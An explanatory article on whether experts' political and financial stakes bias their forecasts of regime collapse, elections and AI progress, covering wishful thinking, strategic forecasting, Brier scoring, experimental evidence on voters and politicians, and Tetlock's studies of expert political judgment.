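# Do experts' political stakes bias their forecasts of regimes, elections and AI?

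## What does it mean for a stake to bias a forecast?

Expert forecasting means asking specialists how likely a future event is, such as a government falling within the year, a party winning the next election, or artificial intelligence (AI) becoming able to do some job as well as a person. Ministries, investors and voters rely on these forecasts because they have no good way to make their own. But people who know a subject well have often given years to it because they care about it, and many stand to gain or lose by what happens. A scholar of a dictatorship may have friends in its prisons, and an engineer who forecasts AI progress may own shares in an AI company. Do such attachments distort forecasts, and if so, do they make the forecaster too hopeful or too afraid?

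When experts err at random, some too high and some too low, averaging their forecasts removes much of the error. When a shared stake pushes them all the same way, the error stays in the average, and adding more experts with that stake only makes a wrong number look more reliable. A reader who knows the size of this bias can subtract it, but a reader who knows only that an expert has a stake can't tell how large the bias is, or whether there is any. Experts also often know so much about a subject because of the same attachment that might distort their judgement.

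### Stakes and the directions they push

A stake is anything that makes a forecaster better or worse off if an event occurs, or if other people believe the forecast. Political preference is the most obvious kind, but money, career and reputation also count. A forecaster can have a stake in the event, in what people believe about it, or in both. An exiled politician gains if the regime at home falls. A political risk consultant may not care whether it falls, but sells more advice to clients who think it might.

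Directional bias is error in the same direction across many forecasts, whatever its cause. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes bias, which is predictable error, from noise, which is error in unpredictable directions. An analyst who year after year gives a 40% chance to events that happen 20% of the time has a directional bias. One who gives an event 5% on Monday and 35% on Friday, for no reason related to the event, is noisy but may still be right on average.

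Desirability bias, or wishful thinking, means giving an outcome a higher probability because one wants it. The psychologists Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, define it as a causal influence of preferences on expectations. This excludes optimism that comes only from ignorance of the risks, and cases where a candidate's supporters expect victory more often than opponents do, but not because they support the candidate. Krizan and Windschitl also set aside events that the forecaster can influence. A general who wants a coup and commands the troops needed to stage one has good reason to think it likely.

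Pessimism bias means giving bad events higher probabilities than the rate at which they occur. Dread is only one possible cause. Some people overstate the chance of almost any event when they answer on a percentage scale, and they will look like pessimists if all the questions concern disasters. The political scientist Little notes in *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* that a test of pessimism itself would ideally compare forecasts of bad events with forecasts of neutral or good ones.

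A stake might push a forecast toward the feared outcome for several reasons. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out in *Wishful Thinking about the Future* that people lower their hopes to brace for a loss, and that some avoid voicing optimism for fear of tempting fate. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues mention work on cases where too much optimism does more harm than too much pessimism, which can tilt forecasts toward the bad outcome. An intelligence officer whose superiors will forgive five false alarms but not one missed coup has this kind of stake, whatever the officer thinks of the government.

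Forecasters may also publish a forecast that differs from what they believe in order to influence an audience, which is called a strategic forecast. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) model the incentives mathematically in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*. Forecasters who want to appear well informed shade their numbers toward the consensus, while those competing to be the most accurate exaggerate how far they differ from it. In the basic model, neither motive makes forecasts lean one way on average, since some forecasters shade upward and others downward. A lean appears when the audience rewards one direction, which they call partisan forecasting. It grows with the reward and shrinks as public information improves, which suggests that strategic forecasts lean most where outsiders know least, as with a closed regime or a technology that has no track record.

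A strategic forecast can overstate the chance of an outcome the forecaster opposes. A campaigner who dreads a coup may privately put the chance at 10% but announce 50% to bring people into the streets. If the crowds then deter the plotters, the forecast will look like a false alarm. An honest forecast of 50% would look the same, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning prevented a coup or was never needed.

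### Ten regimes, four forecasters

Suppose two of ten authoritarian regimes fall within a year. The base rate, meaning how often this kind of event happens across all cases, is then 20%. Beforehand, Forecaster A gave each regime a 40% chance of falling, Forecaster B gave each 10%, and Forecaster C gave each the base rate. Forecaster D gave 90% to the two that fell and 30% to the eight that survived.

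Two measures describe their records. The signed error is the average forecast probability minus the share of events that occurred. A plus sign means that the forecaster expected too many falls, a minus sign too few. The Brier score takes the gap between each forecast and its outcome (1 if the regime fell, 0 if it did not), squares it, and averages the squares:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

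Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the measure for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so older scores can be twice as large as modern ones.

| Forecaster | Chance of falling | Signed error | Brier score |
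|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% for all ten | +20 points | 0.20 |
| B | 10% for all ten | −10 points | 0.17 |
| C | 20% for all ten | 0 | 0.16 |
| D | 90% for the two that fell, 30% for the rest | +22 points | 0.07 |

A's forecast misses by 0.6 on each regime that fell and by 0.4 on each that survived, so A's Brier score is (2 × 0.36 + 8 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.20. The same calculation for B gives (2 × 0.81 + 8 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.17. B scores better than A, but the two lean in opposite directions. For anyone who gives every case the same number, the Brier score equals C's 0.16 plus the square of the signed error, which adds 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B. Because squaring removes the sign, the score doesn't show whether a forecaster overestimates or underestimates the risk.

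D leans a little further than A but still has much the best score, because D could tell the doomed regimes from the safe ones. A forecaster can be both skilled and biased, and Kolassa's *The Brier score and its decomposition* explains how to separate the two. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the penalty for stating probabilities that do not match the frequencies, resolution is the credit for telling cases apart, and uncertainty is the difficulty of the task, which no forecaster can change. Here uncertainty is 0.16 for everyone. A gets no credit for resolution and a reliability penalty of 0.04. D gets a larger penalty, about 0.07, but also the full 0.16 of credit.

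Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 30% chance occur about 30% of the time. C is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone who wants to know which regime is in danger. Marinovic and colleagues similarly note that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will be calibrated. Forecasters who vary their probabilities can be badly calibrated and still have no signed error on average, if they overstate some risks and understate others by the same amount.

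A forecaster who believes the chance of an event is p but publishes q should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where lower is better. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by publishing what they believe. Brier wanted this because weather forecasters working under other scoring rules could gain by "hedging", that is, by forecasting something other than what they thought would happen. But this deters strategic forecasts only from people who care about their score. Someone who believes 20% and announces 40% expects to score 0.04 worse, which a campaigner may gladly accept.

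### Why one surprise proves nothing

If an expert gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that alone doesn't show that politics biased the forecast, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Satopää and colleagues call separating bias from noise in forecasts of a single event "difficult, arguably impossible".

Even ten cases give little evidence against either forecaster. If every regime in the example had the 40% chance that A gave it, two or fewer would still fall about one time in six, assuming that the regimes fall independently. If B's 10% were right, two or more would fall about one time in four. Either forecaster could plausibly blame bad luck. With a hundred regimes and twenty falls, that explanation is much less plausible. The chance of so few falls is below one in ten thousand on A's figure, and the chance of so many is about one in five hundred on B's.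 *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar warning that if a forecaster puts ten independent events at 70%, any success rate between about 50% and 90% is consistent with good calibration.

Independence is itself a generous assumption. Neighbouring regimes that depend on one foreign patron may stand or fall together, and polls that miss one party's voters in one state tend to miss them in others. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, put this into a formula. Let a forecaster call N contests in each of T elections, let σ² be the variance of a single call's success, and let ρ be the correlation between successes in the same election. The variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

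σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

Adding contests shrinks the left-hand term but not the right-hand one. If ρ is 0.5, fifty states in a single election provide about as much information as two independent contests. Many forecasts from one year may therefore provide very few independent tests.

People are also more likely to notice events that surprised them. Every forecaster in the table seems to have underrated the danger to the two regimes that fell, A by 60 points, C by 80, and even D by 10. A fair count has to include the cases where nothing happened, because experts will look complacent or hysterical depending on whether someone collects only famous collapses or only false alarms.

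### Four tests

Evidence that a stake biases forecasts has to do more than catch an interested expert in a mistake. It should meet four conditions.

1. Forecasts differ by preference. People who want the event give it a different probability from people who do not.
2. The gap runs in the direction that the stake predicts.
3. Once the outcomes are in, the error is larger on that side.
4. The pattern holds when the preferred side changes.

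Investigators need to predict the direction of a bias, and give a reason for it, before they see the results. A stake can push a forecast toward hope or toward fear, so an investigator who predicted neither could count a difference either way as confirmation. For example, wishful thinking should lead a regime's opponents to give its fall a higher probability than its supporters do, while bracing for disappointment should lead them to give it a lower one.

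A gap between two camps' forecasts does not show which camp is mistaken. Suppose a regime's opponents put the chance of its fall at 35% and its supporters put it at 5%. If such regimes fall 20% of the time, both camps err toward their wishes. If they fall 35% of the time, the opponents are right, and their hostility did not make their forecast less accurate. Only outcomes can settle the question, so forecasts of distant events stay in doubt for a long time. Two groups of AI researchers may disagree about 2050 in just the way their interests would suggest, but nobody can compute either group's error yet.

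The error also has to be measured separately for the regimes a forecaster opposes and those they favour, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a fifth forecaster, E, opposes five of the ten regimes and sympathises with the other five. E gives each opposed regime a 35% chance of falling and each favoured one 5%, and one of each kind falls. E's average forecast is 20%, which matches the share of regimes that fell, so the overall signed error is zero. But E's forecasts were on average 15 points too high for the opposed regimes and 15 points too low for the favoured ones, which is the pattern we would expect from wishful thinking.

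Another mistake is to treat a general belief as wishful thinking. Someone loyal to the governing party who overrates its chances may be wishing, or may simply believe that governing parties usually win. Forecasts made after that party goes into opposition can help distinguish the two, because wishful thinking should now inflate the opposition's chances, while the belief should still inflate the government's. Similarly, a critic of left-wing dictatorships who thinks they are all about to collapse should also be asked to forecast the fate of right-wing ones.

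### Explanations that need no wishing

Experts can disagree about politics for intellectual reasons, regardless of which outcome they want. Marinovic and colleagues note that forecasters can start from different opinions and interpret the same public information using different models. For example, two scholars might learn that a dictator's soldiers have gone unpaid. One thinks regimes fall when armies defect, and sharply raises the estimated chance of collapse. The other thinks regimes fall when ruling elites split, and barely changes the estimate. But theories and preferences tend to go together, since a person who believes that strong states keep the peace is likely to view strong states more favorably. A gap between political camps may therefore reflect different theories. Comparing cases in which the preferred side changes can separate the effects of theory and preference only where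 the two predict different forecasts. Even then, a person may have adopted a theory because its conclusions were welcome, and no table of forecasts can rule that out.

Forecasters also disagree because they have different information, and in this case outcomes are more helpful for detecting bias. Satopää and colleagues use the example of a coin tossed twice. A forecaster who knows nothing gives two heads a 25% chance. A forecaster who has seen the first toss says 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. The two always disagree by 25 points, but neither is biased, because over many rounds the informed forecaster's answers also average 25%. Good but unequal information therefore produces no consistent error in either direction. But a forecaster who hears from only one camp and takes its news for the whole picture will lean to one side, perhaps badly, even without wishing for a particular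 outcome. Krizan and Windschitl stress that an investigator who wants to rule this out has to control for what people know as well as how much.

Selection into a profession can also make it look as if a stake has biased a forecast. People who think a regime is brittle may be more inclined to spend a career on its dissidents, and people who expect AI to transform the economy may be more inclined to join a company that builds it. Their forecasts match their interests because the forecasts led them to those careers. Comparing insiders with outsiders cannot distinguish selection from bias. That requires forecasts the insiders made before their careers began or after their interests changed.

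Preferences can follow expectations even without a change of career. Voters sometimes start to favor a candidate because they expect them to win, which researchers call the bandwagon effect. Officials may likewise come to accept a regime once they expect it to last. In a survey taken on a single day, the correlation between preferences and expectations looks the same whichever one influences the other.

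These alternatives are hard to rule out with ordinary data. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, observe that rational and motivated learning often look alike. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard study designs often undermine causal claims. Strategic forecasts are a further problem, because a published number can meet all four conditions while the private belief behind it is sound. For this reason, Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, caution against treating survey forecasts as a direct measure of what forecasters expect. Marinovic and colleagues consider comparing named forecasts with anonymous ones, where forecasters should have less to gain from posturing, but warn that forecasters often submit the same figure in both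 settings.

An experimenter can avoid most of this problem by randomly assigning which outcome each participant wants. If a coin toss decides which of two outcomes will pay a participant money, then differences in theory, information, profession or prior expectation can't explain why people think an outcome is more likely when they stand to gain from it. Experiments on wishful thinking work this way, though they mostly involve card draws or contests and ordinary people with a few dollars at stake.

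## Do people expect what they want to happen?

Psychologists have usually tested wishful thinking with a marked deck of cards. The experimenter tells participants how many cards are marked, makes drawing a marked card a good outcome for some and a bad one for others, and asks about the next card. Everyone knows the odds, so any difference between the two groups' answers must come from what they want. Participants asked to predict whether the next card will be marked tend to predict the outcome they want, but those asked to estimate the probability of a marked card often show no bias.

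### A candy bar on a basketball game

Park and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds for events without stated odds. They showed 269 students about six minutes of a college basketball game between a red team and a white team. A coin toss assigned each student a team, and the student earned a candy bar if that team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by one point. Some students then said which team would win, and the rest said which team was more likely to win. The two questions are logically equivalent, and both allowed only two answers.

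| Question | Red team's backers who chose red | White team's backers who chose red | All who chose their own team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which team will win? | 76.3% | 25.9% | 75.4% |
| Which team is more likely to win? | 70.5% | 68.9% | 48.9% |

Students asked which team was more likely to win mostly chose red, whichever team they had drawn, while students asked to predict the winner mostly chose their own team. The wording therefore made a clear difference only to the white team's backers. Park and colleagues repeated the test with a filmed obstacle race, and again the wording mattered only to students backing the athlete in the weaker position.

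The proposed explanation is that people think a hunch is an acceptable answer when they are asked for a prediction. In a separate study, 101 people imagined a coworker asking about a close football game, and rated whether the coworker wanted an assessment or a hunch. On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant a hunch, they averaged 3.3 for the prediction question and 2.9 for the likelihood question, a small difference in the expected direction. Someone who answers with a hunch can predict that their favorite team will win without believing anything false about its chances.

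Experts also predict outcomes that they consider unlikely. Park and colleagues cite work on petroleum exploration in which many industry experts predicted that a well would succeed even though they had put its chances below 30%. A scholar who tells a journalist that a regime will fall may likewise think this less likely than the statement suggests, so a collection of such statements could overstate how wishful experts' beliefs are.

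### Voters and their candidates

Asking for a percentage does much less to reduce wishful thinking among people who care about the outcome. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (Delavande and Manski, 2012) analysed an online panel of American adults around the 2008 presidential election and several statewide races in 2010. Committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30 percentage points over each candidate's chance of winning. When people changed candidates, their expectations changed too, and voters at every level of schooling favoured their own side in their forecasts. *Wishful thinking in the 2020 U.S. presidential election* (Smith, Windschitl and Crawley, 2026) collected both outright predictions and probabilities from 329 people who preferred either Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Preferences correlated at 0.69 with the predictions and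 0.63 with the probabilities, where 1 would be a perfect match. About 82% of Trump's supporters and 86% of Biden's predicted that their own candidate would win.

The bias is much easier to find in voters than in card players, and *More than Wishful Thinking* (Meffert, Huber and colleagues, 2009) discusses two explanations from the psychologist Paul Price. One is that preferences created in a laboratory are too weak to produce it, and Price did obtain wishful thinking when he set two social groups against each other. The other is that voters spend their time with people who agree with them and may mistake their friends for a fair sample of the country, even if they have no wishful thinking. Surveys of voters pick up both effects, so the 20 to 30 points probably overestimate the effect of desire alone.

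Surveys taken on a single day also cannot rule out the bandwagon effect, in which people come to favor the candidate they expect to win. Krizan, Miller and Johar tested for it in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2010) by following uncommitted young voters through the last month of the campaign. *Does wanting to vote for a candidate affect whether you think they'll win?* (Markman, 2010) describes the design. Once a week for four weeks, participants used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate how far they leaned toward Barack Obama or John McCain and who they thought would win. If wishes drive expectations, leaning toward McCain one week should predict more confidence in him the next. A bandwagon effect would show the reverse order, with confidence in McCain predicting a later lean toward him.

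Preferences predicted later expectations, but not the reverse. The effect was larger among people who identified more strongly with a party, and it remained after Krizan, Miller and Johar controlled for how popular participants thought each candidate was. This is good evidence against the bandwagon explanation, at least for these voters. It is weaker evidence that people's preferences caused their expectations, because the study did not randomly assign preferences. For example, new friends might persuade a student to support Obama and, a week later, convince the student that Obama was ahead.

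In *Wishful Thinking and Social Influence in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, more than 19,000 people gave probabilities for the results in individual states. Republicans gave McCain higher chances and made less accurate forecasts overall. But Obama won, so Democrats would have been more accurate even if they were just as wishful. A single election cannot show which party's supporters are more biased.

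Averaging people's forecasts can cancel out opposite biases. In *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012), individual citizens' biases balanced out, and the group's forecast beat both the prediction market Intrade and FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecast. This worked because the group included supporters of both candidates. Averaging would help less with a panel of specialists who nearly all want a dictator gone.

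Wishful thinking varies among partisans and has changed over time. According to *Partisan Wishful Thinking in Polarized Times*, nine in ten American voters now expect their preferred presidential candidate to win, up sharply from two decades ago, and growing hostility toward the other party can account for a sizable share of the rise. In *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, only people who scored high on a measure of hope expected their own party to do especially well, while those who scored low showed no sign of wishful thinking. If that result holds for experts, the same politics could affect one scholar's forecasts more than another's.

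### When the votes are in

If wishes make people reject evidence, an election result should not bring the expectations of opposing camps closer together. German parties usually have to form a coalition to govern. The federal election of 26 September 2021 offered a test because its result narrowed the possible coalitions but left several open. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Wishful thinking in response to events*, asked 2,019 people which parties would govern, first between 13 and 21 September and again between 4 and 13 October.

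Before the vote, 11% of respondents named the three parties that eventually formed the government, which were the Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats. Afterwards 61% did. The gap in expectations between people who liked a party and people who disliked it shrank for most parties and grew for none. Before the election, people who felt warmest toward the Greens were about 38 percentage points more likely to expect them in government than people who felt coldest, compared with 10 points afterwards. The gap fell from 39 points to about 8 for the Free Democrats, and from 36 to 24 for the Christian Democrats, who had led the outgoing government. A second survey of 3,590 people gave much the same results.

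The remaining gaps reflected a general lean toward preferred outcomes, not just a few stubborn supporters naming a favourite. After the election, Barnfield and colleagues also asked respondents to rate how likely six possible coalitions were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings were about 21 points higher for coalitions of the parties respondents felt warmest toward than for coalitions of those they felt coldest toward. Among the seven coalitions that the news media were seriously discussing, the difference was about 10 points, even after controlling for betting odds. The ratings also followed the odds closely, so respondents were using the public evidence while leaning toward their wishes.

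Barnfield and colleagues distinguish static wishful thinking, a gap at one moment between the expectations of people who want different outcomes, from dynamic wishful thinking, in which that gap widens as new information arrives. They found only the static kind. So if a regime's opponents expect it to fall sooner than its supporters do, that doesn't show that either side ignored recent news. Both sides may have drawn the same lesson from the news and still disagree because they started with very different expectations.

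### How a wish could turn into a belief

Most explanations of wishful thinking rely on motivated reasoning, in which people steer their reasoning, usually without noticing, toward a conclusion they want. In the standard account, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people try to build a case for that conclusion that would seem reasonable to a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion only if the available evidence allows it. She called these limits reality constraints. They would explain why the German gaps shrank, since after the count it was harder to make a reasonable case for some coalitions.

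The case-building can go wrong at three points. Take a supporter of the governing party who wants to know whether it will win.

1. **Search.** The supporter looks for reasons why the party might win, remembers its past comebacks and reads friendly commentators. Each fact may be true, but the collection is lopsided.
2. **Scrutiny.** A bad poll arrives, and the supporter checks its sample size and the pollster's record. A good poll passes without inspection, so weak evidence survives if it is welcome.
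3. **Updating.** The supporter raises the party's chances a lot after good news and lowers them only a little after bad news. Over a campaign in which the good and bad news balance, the forecast drifts upward.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran experiments on how people choose and judge arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants who could choose their sources sought out arguments from their own side. They also argued against opposing arguments and readily accepted friendly ones. Their attitudes became more extreme as a result, particularly if they held strong views or knew a lot about politics. If knowledge gives people better objections to unwelcome evidence, experts could be more prone to this bias than the public. But the participants were evaluating policies, so researchers couldn't score their answers against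 an outcome.

*The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) tested how people update a real forecast. Before the 2016 US presidential election, 900 people said whom they wanted to win and whom they expected to win, then read evidence that favoured one candidate and gave their expectations again. The most informative participants were those who wanted one candidate but expected the other, because evidence for their preferred candidate contradicted their prior belief. People changed their expectations more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected. There was little sign that they favoured evidence just because it confirmed their existing belief.

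### The case for prior beliefs

Critics reply that people can react differently to the same evidence without wanting to reach a particular conclusion. Suppose Ann supports the government and gives it a 70% chance of re-election, while Bob supports the opposition and gives the government 30%. A new poll favours the government. Ann trusts the pollster and thinks such a poll is three times as likely if the government will win as if it will lose. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should multiply her odds by three, which raises them from 7:3 to 21:3, a probability of about 88%.

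If Bob trusts the pollster as much as Ann does, his odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%, and the gap between them narrows from 40 points to 31. If he instead remembers that this pollster overstated support for the last government, and so multiplies his odds by only 1.5, he arrives at 39% and the gap widens to 48 points. Both have applied the rule correctly, but an observer who saw only their answers would conclude that Ann had welcomed good news and Bob had resisted bad news.

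Barnfield and colleagues stress that either account can produce any of the patterns they looked for, whether the camps converge, move in parallel or grow apart. Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand later made a related criticism of the usual experiments, in the work on causal inference described earlier. An experimenter who changes whether information suits a person's politics usually also changes whether it fits what that person already believes. The 2016 study avoided part of this problem by separating wishes from expectations about the winner. But it did not separate wishes from trust in the source, and the example depends on Bob's trust in the pollster.

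The dispute is partly about where such trust comes from. If Bob distrusts the pollster because its past polls were wrong, he is reasoning well. If he looked for its past mistakes only after reading an unwelcome result, his preference affected which evidence he sought. A survey that begins when Bob reads the poll can't distinguish these cases. Only experiments that assign preferences at random, like the basketball game, can rule out the influence of prior beliefs, and they find clear bias in people's predictions but much less in the probabilities they give. The evidence for wishful thinking is therefore clearer when the stakes are trivial than when they are large.

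### Money and imagination as cures

Paying people for accurate predictions has not stopped them from favouring the outcome they want. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) promised American football fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting one game. Even for $50, fans whose favourite team was playing were far more likely to pick it than neutral fans were. Smith and colleagues list three earlier studies, going back to the 1960s, in which incentives also failed to reduce wishful thinking. If partisans knew the truth and merely said what their side likes to hear, a reward for accuracy should have brought out their real expectations. These results therefore suggest that most people believe their hopeful forecasts, although a small bonus may not outweigh the discomfort of betting against one's own side.

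Asking people to consider the opposite result has not done much better. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Markman and Hirt (2002) in which some participants wrote about one team winning an upcoming college football game before predicting the result. The exercise changed the expectations of people who supported neither team but left the gap between the two teams' fans in place.

Rose and Aspiras (2020) reported a more promising method. About a month before the 2016 presidential election, they asked participants to imagine seeing the world through the eyes of someone with different voting preferences. This brief exercise weakened the link between the candidate people wanted and the one they expected to win in two studies, one with about 45 people per condition and the other with about 100.

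Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on 2 November 2020, the day before the next presidential election. They randomly assigned 329 participants to three groups. A control group of 108 forecast the result. A second group of 111 first read an instruction to imagine a voter with the opposite preference. The remaining 110 read the same instruction and also had to say whom that voter would expect to win. Everyone was paid $1 and could earn another $1 for naming the winner.

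The exercise made no detectable difference to predictions or probabilities. Smith and colleagues could rule out an effect even a third as large as the one Rose and Aspiras had found. Yet participants recognized the bias in other people. In the group that had to answer for an imagined opponent, 93% of Biden's supporters said a Trump supporter would predict a Trump victory, and 74% of Trump's supporters said a Biden supporter would predict a Biden victory. They then made their own forecasts in the same partisan way.

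The later experiment shows that the method is unreliable, but it does not prove Rose and Aspiras wrong, because the two experiments differed in date, election and bonus, among other things. Smith and colleagues suggest that imagining an opponent does not correct the information people have already collected, or remove the feeling that predicting a loss is disloyal. An analyst who relies on exiles for news of a country would have the same problem, since imagining the government's point of view does not provide better sources inside the ministries.

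People seem to become more realistic when their forecasts will soon be checked. Barnfield and colleagues cite findings that students overestimate their marks before an exam but judge them more realistically afterwards, and that wishful thinking about elections fades as polling day approaches. The effect has limits, since the participants in the 2020 experiment knew the election was a day away. But it gives a reason to expect more bias in forecasts about the distant future, which nobody will check for years.

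### Does training protect professionals?

Studies of ordinary voters disagree about whether knowledge reduces wishful thinking. Smith and colleagues cite some in which better educated or better informed people showed less of it, and others in which knowledge and experience made no difference. Meffert and colleagues propose that committed partisans have more accurate expectations overall because they follow politics closely, but still misjudge the party they love and the parties they dislike. Experts with strong political views might likewise forecast well in general but less well on the cases that matter most to them.

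The most encouraging evidence comes from law. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) gave statutory interpretation problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They varied politically charged details that should not have affected the legal answer. The public's answers followed their cultural values, and the students' answers did so only slightly less, while the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The judges were nonetheless as divided as the public over climate change and the legalisation of marijuana. Their training seems to have protected their legal judgement without making them impartial in general.

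This protection may not extend to forecasting. Judges interpret statutes constantly, using methods their profession shares, and their colleagues will criticise a bad argument. Someone who forecasts the fall of governments has few cases to practise on and may wait decades to learn whether a forecast was right. The judges were also deciding what a law meant, so no later event could prove them wrong.

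Politicians are a closer test, because they know elections well and have a great deal at stake in them. *Electoral Overoptimism among Political Elites* (2025) found that Swedish local politicians substantially overestimated their party's chance of winning government office. The bias was larger among opposition politicians and among leaders, though leaders were more overoptimistic than their colleagues only when their party had recently gained in the polls. This pattern fits asymmetric updating, with leaders responding more strongly to good news than their colleagues do. It doesn't support the idea that leadership experience corrects the bias.

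*Wishful thinking in mass–elite electoral expectations* (Mongrain, Kuraishi and Soontjens, 2026) compares politicians with citizens. In the two surveys that Mongrain and Kuraishi presented from this work, respondents judged which parties were likely to govern and how their seat counts would change. Partisanship and wishful thinking affected the answers of both groups. Campaign staff may also be prone to wishful thinking. *Campaigns' Overconfidence Outweighs Fear in Election Predictions*, Poliscidata's summary of a survey of nearly 200 US campaigns in 2012, reports that staff were more often confident of victory than anxious about defeat, especially in campaigns for incumbents and for higher offices. Hope influenced their estimates more than fear of losing did.

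Some of this optimism may come from misreading the public. People tend to assume that others share their opinions, which psychologists call projection. A politician who overestimates support for their party's policies is likely to overestimate its vote too.

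## Do experts' politics explain their errors when forecasts are scored?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock watched political advisers on the left and the right explain away their failed predictions about the Soviet Union. Brand (2007) recalls in *Ignore confident forecasters* that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous fool, conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent, and neither side seemed to learn much from being wrong. Tetlock set out to collect forecasts that nobody could reinterpret afterwards. Over almost twenty years he gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

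### Three answers to each question

Most of these experts had a doctorate, and they averaged twelve years' experience in their field, according to a summary titled *Expert Political judgment*. Tetlock typically gave them three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground at the next election, holding its position or strengthening it. The experts rated each outcome from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. Experts often avoid being proved wrong by being vague, and numerical ratings prevent this. An expert who says that something "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments*.

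Tetlock had to promise anonymity before wary professionals would take part. They therefore had no audience to influence and little reason to give strategic forecasts. But bad answers also had no consequences for them, so they may not have tried as hard as they would have in public.

He scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. This scoring heavily penalizes overconfidence. Suppose an expert puts 80% on one of three outcomes and 10% on each of the others. The Brier score, averaged over the three, is 0.02 if the favoured outcome occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't (lower is better). Someone who gives each outcome one third always scores 0.22. The confident expert has to be right about 57% of the time to match that.

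As a group, the experts did only slightly better than this blind guess, though they beat Berkeley undergraduates. According to a press account quoted in the blog post *the dismal performance* (2010), the vast majority did worse than chance. But in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the book never showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. It did show that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and to beat simple base rates on questions such as whether a leader would lose office.

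### The Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada

Tetlock had already reported some of the most embarrassing forecasts, which were five-year forecasts for three countries, in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998). The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, South Africa's white minority gave up power in 1994, and Canada held together, though Quebec's separatists lost a 1995 referendum by only about one percentage point.

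| Country | Specialists | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 38 | 27 | 71% |
| South Africa | 26 | 15 | 58% |
| Canada | 29 | 15 | 52% |

Together the specialists were right 36 times out of 93, or 39%. Even those who were at least 80% sure were right no more than 40% of the time. On a three-outcome question, that record would give an average Brier score of about 0.30, much worse than the 0.22 from blind guessing.

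These results are strong evidence of overconfidence but weak evidence of anything else. All 38 Soviet specialists were forecasting the same history, so their 27 wrong answers are closer to one failure than to 27 independent ones, and the table covers only three cases. The errors also have no obvious common direction. Most Soviet specialists expected the regime to last, for reasons rooted in the history of their field. But about half the Canada specialists were wrong about a country that survived, so expecting the status quo to last is unlikely to explain all the errors.

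### "Almost right"

In 1998, Tetlock was mainly interested in how specialists responded when their forecasts failed. They mostly kept the theories behind those forecasts, using what he called belief-system defences, arguments that a wrong prediction did not discredit the theory that produced it.

Some experts defended a failed forecast by saying it was almost right. A specialist who had expected the Communist Party to hold on could point to the coup of August 1991 and argue that more competent plotters would have saved it. A specialist who had expected Canada to break up could point to the Quebec referendum. Others said the event would still happen, only later. Others said that conditions had changed and the forecast no longer applied, for example because it had assumed that the South African government would go on refusing to negotiate. Some dismissed forecasting itself, arguing that politics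 is too unpredictable for a wrong answer to count against anyone's understanding of it.

Experts used these arguments selectively, though any of them can be fair and the Quebec vote really was close. According to the summary in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), experts with a strong need for closure, who like to settle questions quickly and dislike ambiguity, accepted "what if" scenarios that rescued their theories and rejected those that threatened them. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence, for example, might insist that the Cuban missile crisis never came close to war, but later argue that his own failed forecast nearly came true.

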